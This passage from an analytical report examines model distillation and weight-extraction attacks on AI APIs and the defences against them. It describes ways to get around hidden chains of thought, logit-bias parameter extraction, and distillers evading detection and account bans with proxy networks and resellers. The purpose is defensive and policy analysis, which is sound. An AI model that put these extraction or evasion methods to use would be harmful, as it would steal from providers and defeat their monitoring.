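Lambert's main technical argument is that in reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, because the reward strengthens or weakens what the model itself tends to do. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power, and another model's answers can't replace them. A teacher model could still grade the attempts, and Anthropic did see DeepSeek using Claude this way. Lambert thinks this was a small experiment. He argues that at full scale the strongest models cost too much to use as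 graders, and that such grading is too messy to give a large improvement.

Lambert expects distillation to help most at the start of post-training, when a developer moves into a new field. American models are far ahead on CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, so a few good solutions from one of them could give a rival developer its first training set. The rival would still have to produce more data, filter it and run extensive reinforcement learning. The strongest model is also not always the best teacher. Open projects have had trouble using the newest models as teachers, and some students got worse after training on a stronger teacher's outputs. As companies spend more on reinforcement learning, Lambert expects distillation to account for a shrinking share of a model's final performance.

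*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay, takes a similar view. Its author thinks frontier outputs are a fantastic way to get a model started on reasoning, but not the main reason for Chinese progress, and doubts that losing access to them would hold Chinese companies back much.

These arguments are convincing about the later stages of training and less so about the first. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model solves none of the problems in a new field. Distilled solutions may save months, even as a small part of the training, if the developer has no other way to get the model to its first correct answers. The two sides disagree mainly about how long the alternatives would take, which nobody has measured. Both also have an interest in the dispute. Lambert builds open models with distilled data, while Anthropic sells the model in question and uses the campaigns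 to argue for tighter export controls on chips.

### What experiments have measured

Early experiments found that imitation was mostly superficial. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet the imitators had copied ChatGPT's confident, orderly style without its accuracy, and on tests of knowledge and coding they did no better than before this training, and sometimes worse.

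Narrow imitation worked much better. A model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on questions of that type. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take either an enormous amount of data or a much better base model. Distillers now have both, since MiniMax's share of the Claude exchanges alone is roughly a thousand times the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments, and the open models they can train are far stronger.

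More recent results come from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. That is around 4 billion tokens, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which reports these scores:

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
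| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student reached between 87% and 97% of the score of its teacher, R1, depending on the test. The smallest did well on MATH but scored little more than a third as high as R1 on AIME. So a student needs enough capacity, and how much capability is lost depends heavily on the test.

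DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning of the student models on text written by R1. Epoch AI says in a footnote that the students learned from R1's full token probabilities, which would make the experiment a poor guide to theft through an API, but this appears to be a mistake. The text did include R1's chains of thought, which American companies hide for their own models, so a rival distilling a closed model would probably get less from the same number of answers.

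Epoch AI also looked for savings across a wider range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of several techniques used, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from larger ones, perform only slightly worse on many tests, though they are weaker at recalling facts. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, which would narrow the tenfold gap between Chinese companies and the American leaders but not close it.

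That guess fits the results so far. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. That lead is short, but it reflects everything these developers do, including their own research. The index may also overstate the capability of distilled models, which Epoch AI suspects do better on popular benchmarks than in general use.

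Embedding models are simpler and can be copied cheaply, and the loss in performance is easy to measure. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find texts with similar meanings. Its API returns the whole list, so every answer is a detailed training target. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) trained copies of commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere for under $300, using about 8.7 million texts and the lists that the APIs returned for them. On search tests similar to the training data, the larger copy of Cohere's model matched the original. On a broader set of tests, with material unlike the training data, it scored 47.1 against the original's 52.8, and the copy of OpenAI's model scored 46.7 against 52.5, so each copy kept about 89% of the original's score.

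### Full access compared with queries alone

Unlike these experiments, *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) directly measured how much protection an enclave adds. It tested image classifiers running on a user's own device. In one condition, the attacker could read all the weights. In the other, an enclave held the whole model and returned only a label for each image, such as "cat" or "truck". The attacker then trained a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture on those labels.

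Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the model an attacker got with full access was on average about 4.3 times as accurate as the one built from queries alone. The ratio ranged from under 2 to almost 7. In one case with ten types of image, the stolen original was right 95.9% of the time and the copy 19.9%. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five existing designs that save time by putting only part of the model in the enclave. Attackers who combined the exposed weights with a public model did nearly as well as with full access, reaching 3.8 to 4.3 times the query-only accuracy. The researchers' own design, TEESLICE, leaves a public model outside the enclave, trains only small additions to it on the private data, and keeps those additions inside. Attackers on TEESLICE reached about 1.2 times the query-only accuracy. In these tests,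 an enclave greatly reduced what attackers gained beyond query access when it held every weight trained on private data.

The fourfold gap is weak evidence about frontier models, because the attacker got so little information from the queries. The researchers capped the number of queries at under 1% of the size of the training set, or fewer than 500 labels for a dataset of 50,000 images. Each label was one of at most a hundred categories, while one answer from a language model can contain thousands of tokens of worked reasoning. More queries would have narrowed the gap, and a company like MiniMax can start with its own capable language model and train it on millions of such answers.

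## Whether defences at the query interface can limit the loss

Parameter extraction relies on a few optional API settings, and a provider can stop the known attacks by removing those settings. Distillation is harder to stop because it needs only the ordinary answers that customers pay for.

### Returning less information

Carlini and colleagues proposed several ways to block their own attack on a model's last layer, but each takes something away from customers or adds work for the provider.

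| Change | Effect on the attack | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Ends it | Customers use the setting to constrain or steer what a model writes |
| Replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens | Ends it | Keeps only some of those uses |
| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same query | Makes it about ten times as expensive | The attack still works without logprobs |
| Add noise to the logits | Ends it if there is enough noise | Makes the model less useful |
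| Limit biased queries on any one prompt | Keeps the attacker from collecting enough logits | The provider must track every customer's queries and catch fake accounts |
| Split the last layer in two, with a nonlinear step between | Removes the pattern the attack exploits | The new layer is very large |
| Pad the last layer with small random signals | Makes the model look wider than it is | Misleads the attacker without stopping the queries |

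Weaker restrictions on the same settings don't work. Suppose an API reports only the top token's logprob and lets customers either lower another token's score by exactly 1 or leave it alone. Lowering the score of token t takes a little probability away from it, and the top token gains a share. If the top token's logprob rises from y to y′, the original probability of t was

p_t = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

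This takes about one query per token but gives only about 6 bits of precision, because the rise is tiny when t is unlikely. However, the researchers thought this API was stricter than any company would build.

If an API hides logprobs but still allows logit bias, an attacker loses little precision. At 3.7 queries per logit, the attack without logprobs recovered 18 bits, compared with 23 bits when the API showed the top five. Stealing the last layer of OpenAI's ada this way would take about 15 times as many queries as the original attack. That would inconvenience an attacker, but the original attack cost only $4.

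After Carlini's team disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive, using measures like those in the table. The team warned that other settings, such as unrestricted control over the randomness of the output, might also leak logits. But every attack they described needs logit bias, and most customers would never notice if it were removed, so this is the easiest loss through the API to prevent.

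### Making answers worse to train on

A provider must return its model's answers, but it can withhold the reasoning behind them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies usually obscure their models' full chains of thought (*Issue Brief: Adversarial Distillation*, 2026). Many APIs return a short summary instead.

Distillers have found ways around hidden reasoning. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Some APIs also return the hidden reasoning in encrypted form, so that the customer can send it back with the next request. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) describes an earlier attack that passed this encrypted text to a cheaper model from the same family, which read it out word for word.

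Their own attack is simpler. They gave the summary and the final answer to a weak, freely available model and had it fill in the missing steps. These reconstructions need not match the hidden reasoning as long as they are about as useful for training. A student model trained on them, and then with reinforcement learning, improved about as much as one trained on full chains of thought. The method worked on summaries from Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

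In these experiments, distillation mostly widened the range of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made those occasional successes reliable, so rough examples were enough to start from. A provider could hide more of the steps in its model's answers, but users such as mathematicians asking for proofs need those steps too.

Another approach is to leave the reasoning visible and make it harmful to learn from. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks its tokens:

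1. Choose a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and a small stand-in for the student, called the proxy. The provider needs a proxy because it doesn't know which model a distiller will train. Measure the proxy's loss, which is higher the worse it performs.
2. Compute g, the direction in which small changes to the proxy's weights θ raise the loss fastest. Save a second copy of the proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is tiny. This copy is slightly worse at the skill.
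3. Before each new token, run both copies and score every possible token x:

   Δ(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

4. Add λΔ(x) to the teacher's own log-probability for x, and draw the token from the adjusted distribution. The number λ sets the strength of the poison.

Tokens that the worse copy favours get high scores. Training on a token makes a model more likely to produce it, so training on these tokens moves a student towards the worse copy. For a very small training step, the proxy's loss rises in proportion to Δ(x).

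Suppose the teacher gives two equally good continuations probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The adjusted weights are 0.6 and 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, so the teacher picks the second continuation 64% of the time. The reader notices nothing, but the student learns from a slightly worse example. Only some choices are between equally good continuations, however, and stronger poisoning makes the teacher choose tokens that are wrong.

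Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a 7-billion-weight teacher and a student from a different model family than the proxy, and compared it with simply making the teacher's choices more random. Antidistillation sampling made the student worse than it had been before distillation while the teacher's accuracy was still 70%, whereas added randomness did so only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. At milder settings, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports about a 40% loss of student accuracy for a 20% loss of teacher accuracy.

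That trade-off is favourable, but it still sacrifices far too much accuracy for a company that sells it. The benefit also may not last. Javaheri and colleagues poisoned a teacher's answers at three strengths, which cut its performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as a student trained on clean answers, and better than a model that had skipped distillation. The strongest poison did lasting damage, but only because it had made the teacher so bad. The student had just half a billion weights, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. But a large company can afford far more reinforcement learning than these researchers could, which should make recovery easier.

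### Poisoning only the suspects

A provider could avoid most of the harm to legitimate users by giving worse answers only to suspected distillers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" to reduce the benefit of distillation. The advisory also reports that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller could, for instance, send the same questions from a clean account and compare the answers.

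The method also depends on telling distillers apart from ordinary customers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every common distillation technique has benign uses, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, generating synthetic data and having a model grade other models' work. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers. A detector that catches 99% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 distillers and 999 ordinary customers.

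For those customers, a secretly degraded answer is worse than a refusal, because they may use subtly faulty code when a refusal would have let them complain or go elsewhere. RAND instead recommends having the system indicate that it cannot or will not answer, and suspending the account in severe cases. The distiller then learns that the provider has noticed, but this approach does much less harm if the provider's suspicion is mistaken.

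Watermarks avoid the problem of false suspicion because they mostly preserve the quality of answers. The provider uses a secret key to nudge the choice of tokens, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. A model trained on enough of that text may pick up the pattern, and the provider can then test for it. A distiller could weaken the evidence by having another model rewrite the answers. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) says that watermarking and audits in general detect copying only after it has happened. The value of even a clear match therefore depends on whether anyone can punish the copier.

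### Controlling who asks and how much

Limiting the query rate of each account does little to slow distillation by an attacker with thousands of accounts. RAND suggests capping the rate of queries made with the same credentials, and gives 100 tokens per second as an example. At that speed, one account would take 48 to 127 years to collect the 150 billion to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimated for the three campaigns against Claude. But Anthropic found a single proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and 20,000 accounts could collect the same amount in one to two and a half days.

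RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about limiting output. Some thought it would be incredibly useful and barely affect legitimate customers, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to those customers. The second group has the stronger argument when the threat is distillation, unless the provider can tell which accounts are controlled by the same party.

Anthropic tries to detect distillation by looking for patterns across accounts. A single distillation prompt may look like an ordinary request for careful data analysis, but the pattern becomes visible when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced some of them to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.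 Anthropic has since tightened checks on the educational, start-up and security-research accounts that distillers most often abused, and it shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud companies.

These are real successes, but detection came after millions of exchanges, and a new account replaced each one that Anthropic banned. CNAS gives three reasons why current defences fall short:

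- **Law.** Companies are unsure whether sharing evidence about customers would breach antitrust law or the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers may disclose. That slows cooperation.
- **Middlemen.** Resellers known as transfer stations supply bought credentials, hide where requests come from and mix distillation with other customers' traffic. One of them, CloseAI, lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary operating expenses.
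- **Adaptation.** Distillers adjust quickly, while slow changes in policy leave gaps that they can study and exploit.

A distiller can also divide a campaign among several companies so that none of them sees all of it. CNAS therefore wants an industry forum where members compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of suspicious activity that do not reveal the prompts. This would work well for repeated templates, but less well if distillers had a model reword every prompt, because changing one word completely changes an ordinary hash.

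Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that private defences are only triage, because a company that distils successfully gains a lot and risks almost nothing. It calls for export restrictions followed by sanctions. The article is strongest on deterrence, but recent events suggest that it underrates what a determined provider can do to protect itself. In December 2026, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that Chinese developers were rushing to distil Google's latest models after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down.

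If developers switched to distilling another strong American model after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down, the crackdowns made distilling those two companies' models harder or riskier, since the developers would otherwise have had little reason to move. This gave the two companies some protection, but the United States as a whole gained much less, because the distillers could still copy a strong American model. One company's defences reduce the total loss only if the alternatives are worse or equally well defended.

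The government's response was still at an early stage in mid-2026. In a memorandum issued on 23 April, NSTM-4, the White House said that foreign entities were distilling American models on an industrial scale, and previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish distillers, but the bill had not become law by June. CNAS also found that existing export rules do not treat answering queries through an API as a controlled export. American providers might therefore remain free to serve a company even after the Commerce Department adds it to the Entity List.

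### Limits built into hardware

RAND's fourth security level includes a physical limit on all data leaving a protected site that holds the weights, imposed for example by using low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests keeping the yearly total below perhaps 5% of the size of the weights, although the right figure needs more research.

The limit is a good defence against bulk theft. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 terabyte, so a limit of 5% a year allows 50 gigabytes out each year. A hacker who had broken into the enclave would need 20 years to send out the whole file.

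At four bytes per token, the 150 billion to 400 billion tokens taken from Claude for distillation would fill 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, about as much as the weights of the trillion-weight model. A limit of 50 gigabytes a year would stop a campaign of that size, but it would leave all customers combined with 12.5 billion tokens a year, or about 400 per second, which is too few for a large commercial service. Even under that limit, a distiller who somehow got the whole allowance would have nearly twice as many tokens as DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

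A provider could sell far more output by running many protected sites, each with its own byte allowance. But a byte limit cannot distinguish output sold to a distiller from output sold to anyone else. It suits a model that a company uses internally for a few tasks much better than one it sells to the public.

RAND has a separate set of measures called "oracle protection" for attackers who learn about a model by querying it. Besides the limit per credential, it recommends making small random changes to outputs, such as adding noise to logprobs. At the highest security level, the time taken to compute an answer must not depend on the values of the weights, so that attackers cannot learn about the weights from response times. These measures help against parameter extraction but do little against distillation, because a student model can still learn from slightly altered answers and doesn't need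 timing information. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

Das, an independent inventor, proposes a more selective limit in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the body that develops internet standards. The limit covers outputs that carry more information than ordinary answers, such as logprobs and the model's internal values. If a business partner is allowed 100 logprob responses, for example, the hardware keeps the count in protected storage and checks it before releasing each one. When the partner asks for a 101st, the model may compute it, but the hardware does not release it. Restoring a copy of the server's software from when the count was 20 does not reset the count.

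Das's counters address a weakness in confidential computing. An attacker who controls the machine around an enclave could roll back a software quota, and attestation doesn't determine whether a particular response should be released. But the draft doesn't specify a protocol, only an architecture, and the system would have to cover every route out of the machine, including debugging tools and links between chips. Das also concedes that customers may still train on any ordinary answers they are allowed to collect, so the counters would protect the information that providers can already withhold with little downside.

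### Private prompts and the need to monitor

Enclaves can also make the most useful defence against distillation harder to run. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, end-to-end encryption of prompts is optional. The service provider can instead decrypt the prompts before passing them to the enclave, so they can be inspected on the way. With end-to-end encryption, the customer can check that the enclave's code does not save or log prompts for later access. Hospitals, law firms and distillers all have good reasons to want that assurance.

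A provider could put a classifier inside the enclave to examine each prompt before the model answers, but single prompts reveal little. Model-stealing campaigns are detectable through repetition across accounts and over weeks, so RAND recommends combining evidence across each user's sessions and across all users at a given time. Doing so would require the enclave to retain prompts, but customers chose it because the provider promised not to retain them.

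As a compromise, the enclave could in principle keep a running score for each account, or release only a coarse label such as "asks for reasoning on mathematics problems", and customers could verify through attestation that nothing else gets out. The provider could then compare labels across accounts, along with the payment details and network addresses it can still see. But every label gives up some privacy, and coarser labels make it easier to hide a model-stealing campaign among ordinary requests.

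Since every party may inspect the enclave's source code, a distiller with a customer account could study the monitoring code for ways to avoid it. The provider could load the detector's weights in encrypted form, as it does with the model's, and leave only the surrounding code public. Customers could then verify how much information the detector releases about them, but they would have to trust the provider about what the detector looks for.
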